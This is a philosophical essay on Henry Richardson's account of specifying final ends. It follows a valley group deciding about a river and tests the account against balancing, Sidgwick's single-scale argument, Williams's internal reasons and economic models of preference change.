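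Specification also differs from deducing a case from a rule. If someone believes that every disturbance of the river is wrong and learns that digging a channel would disturb it, they can conclude that digging the channel is wrong without changing the rule. But the group can't deduce anything about salmon from "a living river" and the facts about the valley. It needs a further premise about what a living river is, and its members have to decide whether to accept one.

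*Specifying Specification* (Paulo 2016) nevertheless argues that specification, once worked out in enough detail, looks astonishingly similar to deduction as legal theorists use the term. Richardson's account lends this some support, since he expected that people could often see what to do simply by inspecting the specified norms. A judge likewise has an easier time once she has decided what a word in a statute covers. Paulo proposes a division of labour between deduction and other forms of reasoning, which fits the valley example well enough. Once the river group has accepted the salmon clause, it can rule out the dam by deduction. But Richardson wanted to explain the earlier step of accepting the clause, and that step still needs explaining whatever we call the whole process.

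Weighing two ends means deciding which matters more in the case at hand, without changing either. An official might decide that protecting houses from floods matters more than the salmon this year, and decide the reverse for a different project. Specifying an end produces a new version of it that applies to similar cases as well. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* says that weighing resolves a conflict by letting one norm win, while specifying dissolves it by finding that the norms don't conflict. Richardson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning describes the competing considerations as being transformed more than compared.

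*On value compatibility* uses COVID-19 vaccine distribution as an example. Officials who want to show equal concern for everyone might aim at equal spending per person, equal access for people with equal need, or equal health outcomes. Only some of these aims fit with the officials' other values. If they can find one that does, they may not have to weigh equality against anything.

In practice people often both specify ends and weigh them. Richardson discussed someone deciding whether to use disposable nappies despite the harm to the environment, and *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* notes that the reasoning included a good deal of weighing. The paper concludes that weighing openly is better, because a finished rule hides how close the decision was. That is a reason to record the deliberation, but it doesn't show that the river group was weighing anything when it worked out what it meant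 by a living river.

### Limits that let more in

Adding words to a norm that sets a limit can loosen it. Suppose the river group began with "leave the river untouched" and, after the talks, says "leave the river untouched in the spawning season". The salmon in this valley spawn in autumn and the farmers would fill the pond in January, which the new norm allows.

| What people do in a year | "Leave the river untouched" | "Leave it untouched in the spawning season" |
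|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Fill the pond in January | Broken | Satisfied |
| Dig in the river during spawning | Broken | Broken |

Whatever satisfies the old norm also satisfies the new one. Richardson's definition requires the reverse, so the group appears to have revised its norm.

Richardson's best-known example has the same form. The parents of a severely malformed newborn ask doctors to let the child die by withholding food and fluids. Their request brings several norms into conflict, including one against killing innocent people and another in favour of respecting parents' reasonable choices. In the 1990 paper, Richardson considered a new version of the norm against killing. Under this version, it is generally wrong to kill innocent human beings who have attained self-consciousness, or who could develop it and would not be better off dead. It is not generally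 wrong to kill human beings who meet neither description. Killing a child in this last group satisfies the new norm but breaks the absolute counterpart of the old one.

The example may count as a specification if we read the definition differently. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* says that a specified norm basically covers fewer types of action, and then, more exactly, that whatever satisfies it must satisfy the original. These two definitions agree for an end such as a living river, but they can give different results for a prohibition. By the first definition, the new norm on killing is a specification because it covers fewer acts, and the old norm also forbade every killing it forbids. The seasonal limit qualifies too, since digging during spawning already broke the old norm.

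Even that reading does not fit all of Richardson's example. A norm can stop forbidding an act without implying anything further about it. But the last part of the new version is the claim that certain killings are not generally wrong, whereas under the old norm they were, if it protected those human beings at all.

Richardson's discussion also suggests a way round the difficulty, which van der Wilt, Grutters and colleagues retell in *Combining value of information analysis and ethical argumentation in decisions on participation* (2018). The people deliberating notice that the norm against killing is itself one specification of a more general norm, respect for persons. They ask what about persons deserves respect, and answer that it is self-consciousness. They then use this answer to specify a different norm about killing. On this account, they have kept the general norm and changed only one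 specification of it.

The river group could do the same. If "leave the river untouched" was only its first attempt to say what a living river required, the group can go back to "a living river" and specify it as "a living river, left untouched in the spawning season", which satisfies the definition on either reading. Whether this describes the group honestly depends on what its members wanted. A member who wanted the river left alone for the sake of the fish gives up nothing she sought for its own sake. But a member who loved the river because nobody had ever interfered with it gives up a final end by accepting the seasonal limit, even if the others call the change a specification.

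Van der Wilt and colleagues apply the method to another limit. Trials of new blood-thinning drugs had left out premenopausal women with an irregular heartbeat, who may have a higher risk of dangerous bleeding on these drugs. One norm requires the expected benefits of a trial to outweigh the harms for those who take part. They consider restricting this norm to participants "who are not altruistically motivated", so that a woman could choose to accept a net risk to help future patients. This may well be a good change, but doctors who enrolled her would satisfy the new norm and break the absolute counterpart of the old one, so it is still hard to see how the new norm preserves the old.

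It makes sense to insist on the stricter reading, at least for ends, because people who say they have kept an end in a more definite form usually mean that achieving the new version will also achieve the old one. On this reading, the seasonal limit specifies "a living river" and revises "leave the river untouched".

### Furlan's objection

Furlan thinks Richardson had two incompatible aims for specification, to keep a norm's content and to change it. Richardson required that whatever satisfies the specified norm also satisfy the initial one, which is supposed to ensure that the new norm respects the old. But he also wrote that specification "offers a change in the set of norms" and that interpretation, of which specification is a kind, "modifies the content of a norm". Furlan considers the reply that people might keep the essential content and change the rest, but doubts that anyone could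 make this reply work.

There is an easier reply for ends. A woman who wants a dog and, after some thought, wants a small dog has changed the content of her want. Any small dog is a dog, so getting one also satisfies her original want. She doesn't need to divide that want into essential and inessential parts. The river group can add the salmon clause to "a living river" in the same way, and both of Richardson's claims are true of it.

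Furlan's objection is much stronger against limits. One reply is that the original norm was never absolute, so people can narrow it without betraying it. "Generally, leave the river untouched" never ruled out every disturbance, so the group can consistently accept that norm and also let the farmers fill a pond in January. But this consistency doesn't show that the seasonal limit meets Richardson's definition. The definition compares the norms' absolute counterparts, which we form by removing "generally", the word on which the reply depends.

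The reply also understates what is lost by making exceptions. On Ross's view, as Furlan presents it, a duty outweighed by another duty remains a reason, arguably with all its original force. If the group still believes that people should generally leave the river alone, filling the pond each January sacrifices something its members value, and they have a reason to ask for a smaller pump. If they believe only in the seasonal limit, the pumping sacrifices nothing they value. *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* similarly warns that people may forget the values they started with once a new rule is in place.

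Richardson allowed a specified norm to stand beside the original or to replace it, and the reply works much better if the original is kept. The members of the river group would then refuse any disturbance during spawning, and would still regret disturbances at other times and try to limit them. If the seasonal limit replaces the original norm, they have given up part of that norm. They may have good reason to, but they can't justify the change just by saying that their first norm was loose.

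Looseness would justify far too much. "Leave the river untouched on Christmas Day" also says when, and it forbids nothing that the old norm allowed. Van der Wilt and colleagues ask that a specified norm capture the force of the general one, and they leave it to the people deliberating to judge whether it does. Christmas Day is an easy case, because the date has nothing to do with why anyone wanted the river left alone. But the group also needs some way to judge between rival specifications, even when they pass every formal test, such as a river with salmon and a river with otters.

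## What could make one specification more rational than another

The river group could specify "a living river" as one to which the salmon return each year, or as one whose flow nobody disturbs. Both versions satisfy Richardson's definition, but they support different options. The salmon version allows a pond filled outside the spawning season, while the flow version rules out both the pond and the dam.

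If the members can only pick the version they happen to like, reasoning has done little to raise the value they put on the pond. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson asks how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily. He answers that she should choose the version that fits best with all her ends, relying partly on trained perception to notice which of them are at stake in the situation. Many philosophers have thought "fit" too loose a standard to settle a conflict rationally.

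### Sidgwick's argument for a single scale

John Stuart Mill held that morality needs one ultimate "umpire" to decide between its rules. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, developed the idea. Richardson's entry on moral reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument to an assumption called the principle of superior validity, which is the opening premise here:

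1. A person can rationally settle a conflict between two considerations only by appealing to a third that is more general and better warranted than either.
2. If the third consideration conflicts with another, she needs a further one above both.
3. These appeals have to stop somewhere.
4. So if she can settle every conflict rationally, she must have one supreme principle.

Two principles cannot share the top, because if they ever conflicted she would need a third above them.

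A supreme principle may be a rule of priority rather than a scale for comparing ends. Tristram Engelhardt, according to Furlan, ranked autonomy above beneficence. Sidgwick wanted a scale because people need to know how far to pursue an end as well as which end comes first. Someone who ranks truth above beauty still has to decide how much suffering an experiment may cause. Sidgwick asked for "a common standard" for comparing truth, beauty and freedom with one another and with happiness, and concluded that only happiness would serve. As evidence he mentioned vivisection, where he said both sides generally argued in terms of utility once the practice came under attack. Perhaps they did, but people can appeal to utility without thinking that nothing else matters. Sidgwick also challenged anyone who rejected his view to say what other principles people should use to organise their activities.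 He had looked for such principles and found none that he thought worth serious consideration.

*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (2014) quotes Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams on the appeal of utilitarianism, which came to look like the most rational moral theory because it promised to resolve every moral issue with "one uniform ultimate criterion". Harsanyi, who derived the weighted sum of utilities, thought utilitarianism was the only ethical theory that consistently let rational tests decide moral questions.

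A claim of commensurability means little unless the scale is available before the choice, because once the group has chosen the salmon, anyone can say that it scored higher. Richardson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that whether people have such a scale is a separate question from whether one option is better. The salmon version could be better even if nobody can measure by how much. People might even do well to reason as if they had a scale when they don't, much as engineers use gas laws that hold exactly only for ideal gases.

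Sidgwick never reached a single supreme principle. Roberts's *A Fundamental Contradiction in Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics* describes the conflict Sidgwick found between a person's own happiness and the general happiness, which he called "the profoundest problem in Ethics". He had no third principle above these two, so by his own standard reason could not settle the conflict. The standard may still be correct, since some conflicts may have no rational settlement. But people who adopt it to avoid arbitrary choices may still face major ones, as Sidgwick, its most careful defender, did.

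### Richardson's reply

Richardson rejects the opening premise. In a passage Garver quotes, he says Sidgwick tied together how general a judgement is and whether it overrides others, though the two can vary independently. Some of our firmest judgements are concrete. A woman may be certain that a farmer was wrong to drown his neighbour's dog, and much less certain of any theory about animals or property. If her theory implied that he did nothing wrong, she would have better reason to doubt the theory than her judgement about the dog.

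A defender of the premise could drop the word "general" and say that conflicts are settled by whatever the person is surest of. Richardson rejects that version too, because several considerations can together settle a conflict even if none of them outranks the two that conflict. Similarly, a historian might date a letter from the paper, the handwriting and a mention of a wedding, none of which would be enough alone.

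Sidgwick's own case for utilitarianism also draws some of the warrant for a general principle from more particular rules. To persuade people who already accept rules about truth and justice, he needed an argument whose conclusion was "superior in validity" to its premises. He proposed to grant the familiar rules some validity, point out where they are vague or conflict, and then show that the principle of utility supports them in general and fills the gaps. The rules thus support a principle that then overrides them. Sidgwick did not rest his whole case on this support, because he also thought that careful reflection showed benevolence to be rational in its own right.

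The American philosopher John Rawls made such two-way support into a method, which he called reflective equilibrium. He wrote that "we work from both ends". People sometimes revise a particular judgement to fit a principle they accept, and sometimes revise the principle to fit the judgement, until their judgements and principles are coherent.

Suppose that the river group removed an old weir ten years ago, and that the members still think it was the best thing they ever did. Removing a weir disturbs the flow, so under the version about flow it was a mistake. They could conclude that they were wrong about the weir, but they are much surer of the weir than of the wording. They say they wanted it gone because it stopped fish from moving upstream to breed. The salmon version has a fault too. Salmon have never got past the waterfall, and the pools above it are full of trout. A group that cared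 only about salmon wouldn't object if somebody netted every trout in them. The members eventually settle on "a living river, in which the creatures native to each stretch can breed". This fits what they think about the weir and the trout, and it allows the pond as long as pumping in January doesn't stop anything from breeding.

An opponent could say that the members did use a single scale, coherence, and chose the version that scored highest on it. Richardson answers that people can also revise their standard of coherence. The members might begin by counting how many of their past campaigns each version would have supported. If the treasurer then points out that they copied half of those campaigns from a national charity's leaflet, they might stop counting that half. No fixed measure determines when they should stop revising, and in Richardson's words, quoted by Garver, it is "the sovereign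 deliberator who declares closure".

A person may revise her ends, her judgements and the standard she tests them by, but not all at once, because she needs some of them to judge the rest. This limits her ability to make almost anything fit and declare closure whenever she likes the answer. For example, a member who thinks copied campaigns should not count must also discount those that favoured the salmon. If she discards only the inconvenient ones, she breaks a standard that she is still using.

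This constraint will not bring everyone to the same version, but Richardson does not need it to, since norms of reasoning can rule out some versions without prescribing one. The group had good reason to drop the version about flow, and might still have been left with several others that fitted equally well. *Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) describes how Richardson later extended this idea to morality. Where moral norms leave a right indeterminate, two people can work out together how to respect it, and their solution can become a new norm if it gains wide acceptance and the moral community eventually ratifies it. On that view, specifying a norm sometimes creates an answer that nobody could have found beforehand. The same may be true of ends, in which case choosing freely among the remaining versions is not a failure of reason.

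### Whether specifying hides a weighing

Critics in medical ethics suspect that the real decision comes before the specification. They would say that the river group had already decided that fish mattered more than an untouched current, and that the new clause only recorded that decision. Furlan reports that Robert Veatch thinks people who specify principles seem to be ranking them within a limited domain. Carson Strong holds that specification needs casuistry, or reasoning from settled cases, to decide which principle has priority.

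Strong tested this on a fuller version of Richardson's example of the malformed newborn. Richardson had specified the norm about parents to say that doctors should respect their reasonable choices "so long as they respect the children's rights". Strong described an infant with trisomy 18, a chromosomal disorder, who has serious heart defects, an oesophagus that does not reach her stomach and a 10% chance of surviving her first year. Her parents do not want surgery, and it is unclear whether she has a right to it. In *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, DeMarco and Ford add that if she does have the right, it overrides her parents' choice under Richardson's clause, whatever else is true of the case. They think that writing the clause meant giving the right that much weight in advance.

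Richardson complained in turn that balancing "tends to mask the real reasons at work". DeMarco and Ford agree that this can happen when people weigh by intuition, and prefer to weigh with reasons. In one of their examples, parents refuse on religious grounds a treatment that would save their child's life at little risk or burden. DeMarco and Ford say the parents' decision counts for less here, partly because parents have a responsibility to protect their child. Someone who gives that reason has largely explained what parental authority is for and could specify the norm accordingly, so talk of weight adds little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Ross's example, in which keeping a promise conflicts with preventing an accident. Calling the duty to prevent the accident "stronger" only embellishes the conclusion that one ought to prevent it.

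It helps to ask whether people can give a reason for a specification other than that one thing matters more than another. The river group could, because the weir reminded its members that they had never objected to disturbing the current as such, so they did not have to weigh fish against current. But suppose one member has thought carefully about both the fish and an untouched current, and wants each for its own sake. The new version leaves out something she wants. If she accepts it because the fish matter more to her, the critics are right about her, and calling the result a better fit would hide what she gave up.

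DeMarco and Ford also argue persuasively against Richardson's distinction between two kinds of balancing. Richardson accepted balancing that a single principle calls for, as when doctors compare the harms and benefits of an operation in order to avoid net harm. He objected to balancing across different principles, where he thought people lacked a common scale. In *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation*, DeMarco and Ford reply that one operation can involve a risk of death, changes in behaviour, loss of physical function and large costs, which have no common scale either. If doctors can sensibly weigh these against each other, it is hard to see why nobody could do the same across principles. This argument counts at least as heavily against Sidgwick as against Richardson's distinction, because the doctors are settling a conflict rationally without the single scale Sidgwick thought they needed.

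Strong's own method was to compare the infant, who had trisomy 18, with two others. One had Klinefelter syndrome and would probably live with fairly mild difficulties, so doctors should operate even if the parents refused. The other was anencephalic, born without much of the brain, and doctors could follow the parents' wish to stop treatment. Strong judged the infant with trisomy 18 to be closer to the anencephalic one, which required deciding that the chance of survival and the extent of mental impairment were the features that mattered. *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* argues that this makes his casuistry very similar to specification. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) maintains that specifying and balancing both appeal to human goods and evils, and so need a theory of the good. Richardson could accept that people make these appeals and still treat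 any theory of the good as open to revision too.

### Fit and experience

Coherence by itself is a weak requirement. A family could organise all its ends around a feud with the next farm, so that the children's education, the choice of crops and the guest list at weddings all served it. The ends would fit together very well, but the family could not tell from this that it was wasting its life.

Coherence can also be unstable. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that a minor change in circumstances can radically change which set of goals is most coherent, so continually pursuing coherence is risky. A river group could favour salmon after a wet winter and otters after a dry one, and never finish anything. The dissertation recommends staying flexible while a plan is new and becoming more reluctant to change it later. Once the group has planted three miles of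 bank with willows to shade the salmon, a slightly more coherent plan is a poor reason to dig them up. Garver notices a related reason why people avoid deliberating about ends. Someone who holds an end for reasons may have to give it up when better reasons appear, so she may feel safer holding it for no reason.

Inertia would only prolong the feud, so the family needs something that its existing ends do not already contain. Several philosophers have looked for it in experience. Mill wrote of "experiments in living", in which people try a way of life and see whether it works. These experiments can teach people about ends only if they have not settled in advance what counts as working. Otherwise they learn only about means. Mill thought that happiness has parts, and a person may discover some of them by living. In his *Autobiography* he recalls asking himself at twenty whether he would be happy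 if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realising that he would not. He found relief in Wordsworth's poems and came to believe that a good life has to cultivate feeling as well as analysis.

The American pragmatist John Dewey took the experimental view further and held that even our ultimate aims should stay open to rethinking. Garver says that Dewey rejected ends in themselves because he thought believing in them encouraged fanaticism. That is a good objection to ends that nobody may question, but people can seek something for its own sake and still be willing to question it.

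Elijah Millgram defended a more detailed account in *Practical Induction* (1997). He argued that people learn what matters by generalising from particular experiences, and he interpreted pleasure as a judgement of value. A farmer might go on one of the river group's dawn walks to please his daughter, find to his surprise that he loves it, and go alone the next week. He would then have evidence about what is worth doing that he could not have got by rearranging his earlier ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares feelings of this sort with the trained sense that lets a chess player spot a threat in a position she has never seen.

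A single pleasant morning is weak evidence, though. The farmer may have enjoyed his daughter's company, or the breakfast afterwards. To find out, he has to compare it with other mornings and with the other things he cares about, and so ask how his judgements fit together. Experience gives him judgements that coherence alone could not produce, and he uses coherence to decide how far to trust them. Whether he has learned anything more than a fact about himself is a further question. Richardson's account can accommodate this role for experience, since his dissertation already included trained perception in specifying ends and his later work treats moral learning as a way of revising the considerations people start from. The objection is much more damaging to the view that people need only arrange the ends they already have.

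Some ends can't be tried out first. A couple cannot have a child for a year to see whether parenthood suits them, so they have to learn from other people's lives. Mill's experiments are more useful in such cases when people live in many different ways. Garver suggests that Mill and Sidgwick made a single scale the test of rationality partly to protect this variety, since people would then not have to defend their ends in public. If so, their reason was practical, and it doesn't support the claim that reasoning requires a single scale.

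### What the agent already cares about

A person may see the argument for a new end and remain unmoved, however well the end fits. Bernard Williams argued in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that someone has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from what she already cares about. He called this starting point her motivational set, which includes her loyalties, projects and emotional reactions as well as her desires. False beliefs do not give her reasons, so a man who wants gin has no reason to drink a glass of petrol that he mistakes for gin. If nothing a man cares about bears on the river, other people may call him selfish or callous, but on Williams's view he has no reason to protect it.

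Williams thought that deliberation can do more than find means, even if it has to start from what someone already wants. He gave the example of a person who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would count as one, where a night at the theatre would be the entertaining evening, not a cause of it. In a later essay, "Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame", he said that deliberation can find a specific form for a project someone has adopted in an unspecific form. He also allowed that imagination can create new desires and remove old ones, and he drew no sharp line between rational thought and inspiration.

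This helps Richardson a good deal, because Williams started from a position close to Hume's and still counted something very like specification as deliberation. An opponent therefore cannot dismiss specification just by insisting that reasons must connect with existing motives. But Williams gave no general test for telling a better version of an entertaining evening from a worse one, so he did not answer the charge of arbitrariness. Richardson still needs to appeal to coherence and experience to answer it.

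Williams's condition also means that an argument can give a reason to one person and none to another. The case of the weir gave the members who were proud of removing it a reason to drop the version about flow, but it gives no such reason to a member who voted against its removal because she thinks people should leave the river alone.

But she may care about more than the river. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Rawls called principle-dependent desires, which can't be described without mentioning a principle, such as the desire to bear one's fair share of a society's burdens. Rawls doubted that anyone could set limits in advance on which thoughts might move people. Suppose this member wants to hold others only to standards she keeps herself, and remembers that she has been watering her beans from the river all summer. She now has a reason, by Williams's own test, to reconsider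 the farmers' pump. But she could also stop using river water on her beans. She would then be keeping her own standard, and the others would have to find another reason for her to accept the pond.

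## Whether a changed end is only new information

A choice theorist can accept that the river group reasoned well about its weir and still deny that any basic preference changed. She may say that the value the members gave the pond rose from 4 to 8 because they learned a fact, became better at enjoying ponds, or found out what they had wanted all along. If she can always redescribe a change of ends in one of these ways, choice theory does not need reasoning about final ends.

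We can test this on two versions of the valley. In the survey version, the members care about salmon but do not know whether the fish would survive the pumping. During the talks, a biologist shows them that the salmon would survive. In the argument version, the members know every relevant fact from the start and change only what they count as a living river, from one whose flow nobody disturbs to one in which native creatures can breed.

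### Learning a fact

Suppose that in the survey version the members value a pond with salmon at 8 and a pond without salmon at 0, and think the two equally likely. The pond is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4 to them. When the biologist convinces them that the salmon will live, the pond's value to them rises to 8, although only their beliefs have changed.

This description makes predictions that could turn out false. If the biologist had found that the salmon would die, the pond's value should have fallen to 0. The members should also have been willing to pay for the survey. Without it, they would prefer the coin toss between the dam and no works, which is worth 5. With it, they have an even chance of a pond worth 8 and an even chance of going back to the coin toss, so they can expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. They could not have expected the survey to raise their valuation of the pond on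 average, since their initial value of 4 already allowed for both good and bad news.

The argument version has no biologist, so the theorist has to find something else that the members were unsure about. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compared a model in which only information changes with a second in which prior beliefs may also change and a third in which desires may change too. Unless the theorist allows desires to change, she needs a belief that the members revised. She could say that they were unsure what a living river is and gave the answer about breeding a 50% chance of being right. The sum is then the same as before.

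In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) doubted that this strategy works in general. A person who learns in the standard way must already have given some probability to whatever she comes to believe, so she must already have thought of it. But the river group may well not have thought of breeding until somebody mentioned the weir. Learning in this way also rules out possibilities for good, so it is hard to explain why someone keeps switching between two preferences. A theorist can get round this by assuming the person has beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes, but Dietrich and List thought this psychologically implausible.

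What the members are supposed to have learned also matters. If they learned that breeding is what matters in a river, they learned something about what is worth wanting, and Richardson could call that deliberation about ends. Such learning would be harder to reconcile with Hume's view of reason. The theorist might say instead that they noticed a conflict between their old wording and their pride in removing the weir. Standard choice theory cannot account for such a discovery, because it assumes that people already see everything that follows from their beliefs. Even if the theorist drops that assumption, noticing the conflict does not determine which side of it the members should give up.

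### Learning to enjoy something

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, offered a way to redescribe a changed end that needs no new facts. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that argument must stop once it reaches a difference in taste. Stigler and Becker proposed that tastes are more like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. An economist who sees behaviour change should therefore keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including prices that shops don't list.

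Their main example was music. Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker replied that what the listener wants is music appreciation, M, which he produces for himself from listening time, t, and skill, S:

M = M(t, S)

Listening to music today makes a person better at appreciating it tomorrow. Stigler and Becker called such skill consumption capital. If a beginner needs two hours to get as much out of a string quartet as a practised listener gets in one, practice halves the time that a given amount of appreciation takes. The listener then seeks more appreciation, as he might buy more of anything that became cheaper. He still ranks amounts of appreciation against amounts of everything else as he did before.

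Heroin use, by contrast, lowers the user's later capacity for euphoria, so she needs more of the drug to get the same result. Stigler and Becker therefore predicted that a tax would have little effect on how much addicts use a harmful good, but a larger effect on a beneficial habit such as music. They also expected younger people to be more attached to music, because older listeners have fewer years left to use any new skill.

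*Demand* (2011), a handbook chapter, connects the theory with Italian survey data. People who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively to popular music. Consumption capital would lead us to expect this, but we would see the same pattern if people with broad tastes were more likely to take up an instrument.

Some people do come to value ponds in this way. If a member of the river group visited a pond in the next valley every Sunday and learned to tell the ducks apart, we would expect her to enjoy the visits more over time, and perhaps to lose that enjoyment if she stopped going. But in the argument version, the members changed their minds in one evening, after somebody reminded them of the weir, and none of them had spent any time at a pond. One of them wants the river to flourish after her death, when she will not be there to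 enjoy it.

The theorist can still say that the talks gave the members a greater capacity to get "living river" out of a pond. But her only evidence for this capacity is the rise from 4 to 8 that it is meant to explain. If the pond had fallen to 2, she could have said that the talks destroyed some capital. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) added a stock of social capital, which other people's influence builds up. If a friend's approval and a good argument both work by adding to some stock, a member who saw the point about the weir looks no different from one who was tired of being in the minority.

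Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis could not be proved directly, and called it "trivial" in the sense that it only told economists to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. They defended it by its results, and used it to ask, for example, whether people follow fashion to gain social distinction, which they can only get from new clothes. They also complained that economists used changes of taste as a crutch whenever their analysis got stuck. But economists who appeal to a stock of capital that nobody can measure separately are using a crutch too.

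### Wanting it all along

The theorist might also say that the members always preferred whatever they would endorse after reflection. On this view, the pond was worth 8 to them from the start, and they were mistaken about their own preferences when they said 4.

People do make such mistakes. *Preference Discovery*, which treats tastes as something people learn about through experience, cites studies in which people failed to predict changes in their own tastes and systematically mispredicted their happiness. It also cites evidence that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate. Someone who has always refused olives may find at forty that she likes them, and we would naturally say that she would have liked them at thirty. The members of the river group, however, decided what a living river is rather than discovering that they like ponds.

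The value of 4 also explains their choices before the talks. They would have given up the pond for a 45% chance of no works, which makes no sense if they valued the pond at 8. The theorist needs the 4 to predict their choices in March and the 8 to predict their choices in June. A preference that they held all along but did not act on until June adds nothing to either prediction.

She could make the claim testable by saying beforehand what counts as reflection, for instance that members must have the facts, be calm and have plenty of time. If several similar groups then reflected separately and all arrived at about 8, it would be reasonable to think the answer was somehow already there. If some arrived at 8 and others at 3, which Richardson's account allows, it would be hard to say which figure they had all preferred from the beginning.

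Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2015), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticised a similar habit among behavioural economists, who treat departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. This assumes that each person has an inner rational agent whose preferences were in order all along. The river group's old wording conflicted with its pride in the weir, so we don't have to assume that its preferences were in order before the talks.

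A good fit also doesn't show that tastes stayed the same. Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* gives conditions, in a setting with a single commodity, under which a person whose tastes change over time makes exactly the plan that someone with unchanging tastes would make. An economist who saw only the plan could fit a stable utility function to it and wrongly conclude that the person's tastes didn't change.

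### Preferences that depend on properties

Some theorists have built models in which basic preferences change. Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) treats preference change as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, not as the mechanical output of fixed desires plus information. Dietrich and List's model explains more about where a new preference comes from. They suppose that a person ranks options by the properties that motivate her, and that different properties may motivate her at different times. She also has a standing view of how combinations of properties compare, which Dietrich and List call her weighing relation.

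Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, showed that preferences have this structure if they meet two conditions, given a mild assumption about which sets of properties can move the person. She must be indifferent between options that share all the properties that move her. And if a further property starts to move her, but neither of two options has it, she must go on ranking those two as before. For choices that involve gambles, and under a further condition on the properties, a number W for each combination can represent the weighing relation. If M is the set of properties that move her, the utility of an option x is

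u(x) = W(the properties in M that x has)

The river group's change of mind is a small example. These weights are invented, and they are added together, which the model allows but does not require.

| Property | Weight | Dam | Pond | No works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall crosses the river | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody disturbs the flow | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Native creatures can breed | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
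| No machinery stands on the banks | 2 | No | No | Yes |

Before the talks, only the wall and the flow move the members. The dam is worth 0, the pond 4, and no works 4 + 6 = 10. After the talks, the weights are the same, but the flow no longer moves the members, and breeding and machinery now do. The dam is still worth 0 and no works is still worth 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, but the pond is now worth 4 + 4 = 8.

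In the survey version, the set of motivating properties also stays the same. The members cared about the salmon's survival all along and only found out whether the pond had that property. Dietrich and List distinguish deliberation that changes beliefs from deliberation that changes which properties motivate someone, and they allow that real discussions often mix the two.

A model with this much freedom could also fit almost anything. Dietrich and List answered that it becomes testable once we add assumptions about which properties can motivate the person, when they do so, or how she weighs them. For example, suppose somebody proposes a low weir with a fish pass and no machinery. It would put a wall across the river and disturb its flow, but the native creatures could still breed. According to the table, the weir was worth 0 to the members before the talks and is worth 4 + 2 = 6 after them,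 so they should now prefer it to the coin toss, which is worth 5 both times. If they still reject the weir out of hand, at least one entry in the table is wrong.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objected that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property count. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the colour of the cup counts predicts the same choice as one in which only taste counts. We could find out which model is right by swapping the cups. But if the properties that count are by definition the person's reasons, as Schwarz suggests Dietrich and List might say, it is no longer clear what attention has to do with whether a property counts.

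Dietrich and List themselves offer the choice theorist one more reply. The weighing relation never changes in their model, so the choice theorist can call it the person's basic preference and say that only the person's perception of the options changed. For example, someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white is indifferent between them, but may prefer one once she notices the difference. Dietrich and List thought that whether to describe such a case as a change in preference or only in perception depended partly on the observer, and that psychology might have to settle it.

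This redescription succeeds, but it gives the theorist little of what she wanted from fixed preferences. A stable ranking of combinations of properties still yields 4 or 8 for the pond, depending on which properties motivate the members that day, so it doesn't answer Sen's question of which preferences to count.

It is more doubtful that the model captures specification. Many of Dietrich and List's examples are shifts in what people care about or attend to. A patient who has had gallstones starts choosing food for her health and stops caring whether it tastes rich, and a businessman who survives a plane crash turns to charity. Neither has found a more definite version of what they wanted before. The model also has no counterpart to the rule that a specified end must preserve the original. The phrase "a living river" does not appear in the table. If we added it as a property, it would have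 to cover the same options before and after the talks, but the only thing that changed was what the members took it to cover.

We could tell the two apart by reminding the members of the flow. If they had just stopped thinking about it, the reminder should lower the value they give the pond back towards 4. If they had concluded that an undisturbed flow was never what made a river alive, they would agree that the pump disturbs the flow and still value the pond at 8. Dietrich and List leave room for such a conclusion, since they say that a person can influence which properties move her by asking herself which are genuine reasons. They leave open whether deliberation can also change the weights. But to explain what made the conclusion a good one, we need something beyond their account, such as Richardson's test of how well it fits the members' other ends.

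### Which values should judge the change

Economists use preferences both to explain what people choose and to judge whether they are better off. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, calls tastes indispensable for both purposes. When people's preferences change, so does the standard for judging the result. Suppose the two sides would have tossed the coin without the talks, but dig the pond after them. The talks left each side worse off by its old values, with 4 instead of 5, but better off by its new values, with 8 instead of 5.

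New facts do not cause this problem. In the survey version, the members of the river group always valued a pond with salmon at 8. If someone had told them in March what the biologist would find, they would have chosen the pond then. In the argument version, they already had all the facts in March and still said 4. This is a practical reason to distinguish the two cases, even for a theorist who can describe both in the same terms. It also helps explain the appeal of stable tastes, which would give economists one standard for both dates.

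One position is that the old values count, because a person has no others when deciding whether to join the talks. On this view, members who could foresee the result would have a reason not to join. But this gives the earlier values authority merely because they came first, and the same rule would require a woman to judge her marriage by what she wanted when she was twelve.

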